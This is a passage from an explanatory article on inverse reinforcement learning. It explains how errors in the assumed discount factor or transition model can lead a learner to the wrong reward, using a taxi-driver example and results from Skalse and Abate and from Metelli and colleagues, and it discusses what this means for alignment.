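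An error in the discount factor matters because shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. Suppose the learner assumes that the taxi driver's discount factor is 0.95 when it is 0.9. The learner can then explain the observed 71% exactly with a reward of 0 for staying at the airport, −38 for driving from there to the station, 2.95 for staying at the station and 40.95 for leaving it. A policy trained on this reward with a discount factor of 0.9 turns to the station only 24% of the time. An error of 0.001 could have the same effect, but only if the potential were 50 times as large.

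A learner restricted to rewards that depend only on the state would have valued an hour at the station at 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them.

That restriction can make the learner more sensitive to errors in its map. In an example adapted from Metelli and colleagues, a driver always chooses a road with a 50.1% chance of arriving on time over one with a 50% chance. If the learner estimates the 50.1% as 49.9%, a state-only reward fits only if it implies that the driver wants to be late or does not care.

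Metelli and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result for unrestricted rewards. If the learner's transition probabilities are off by a total of 0.01 for each state and action in a 10-step task, the estimated set contains a reward within 0.18 of each reward in the true feasible set. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because a small change in a reward's values can still reverse the ranking of policies with similar returns.

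Learning the expert's mistakes along with the reward is not a general solution either. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a reward and a model of the expert's behaviour from a single dataset.

### Imitation and inferring goals

How much these problems matter for alignment depends on what the reward is for. If a robot will work under the same conditions as the demonstrations, its reward only needs to produce the right behaviour there. The ambiguity is then mostly harmless, and a stable update schedule removes a real source of failure. But a system that acts on inferred human goals in new situations needs the reward itself to be right. A smooth training curve is not evidence that it is; the taxi learner's updates, for example, would have looked equally stable with any of the three rewards.

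Skalse and Abate's negative results are about worst-case guarantees, so they do not show that learned rewards are usually far from the truth. They do mean that developers have to check a reward by other means. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and using policy-training methods that allow for errors in the reward. The identification results also suggest deliberately varying the conditions of the demonstrations, because a few under different conditions can reveal more about an expert's goals than many more under the same ones.
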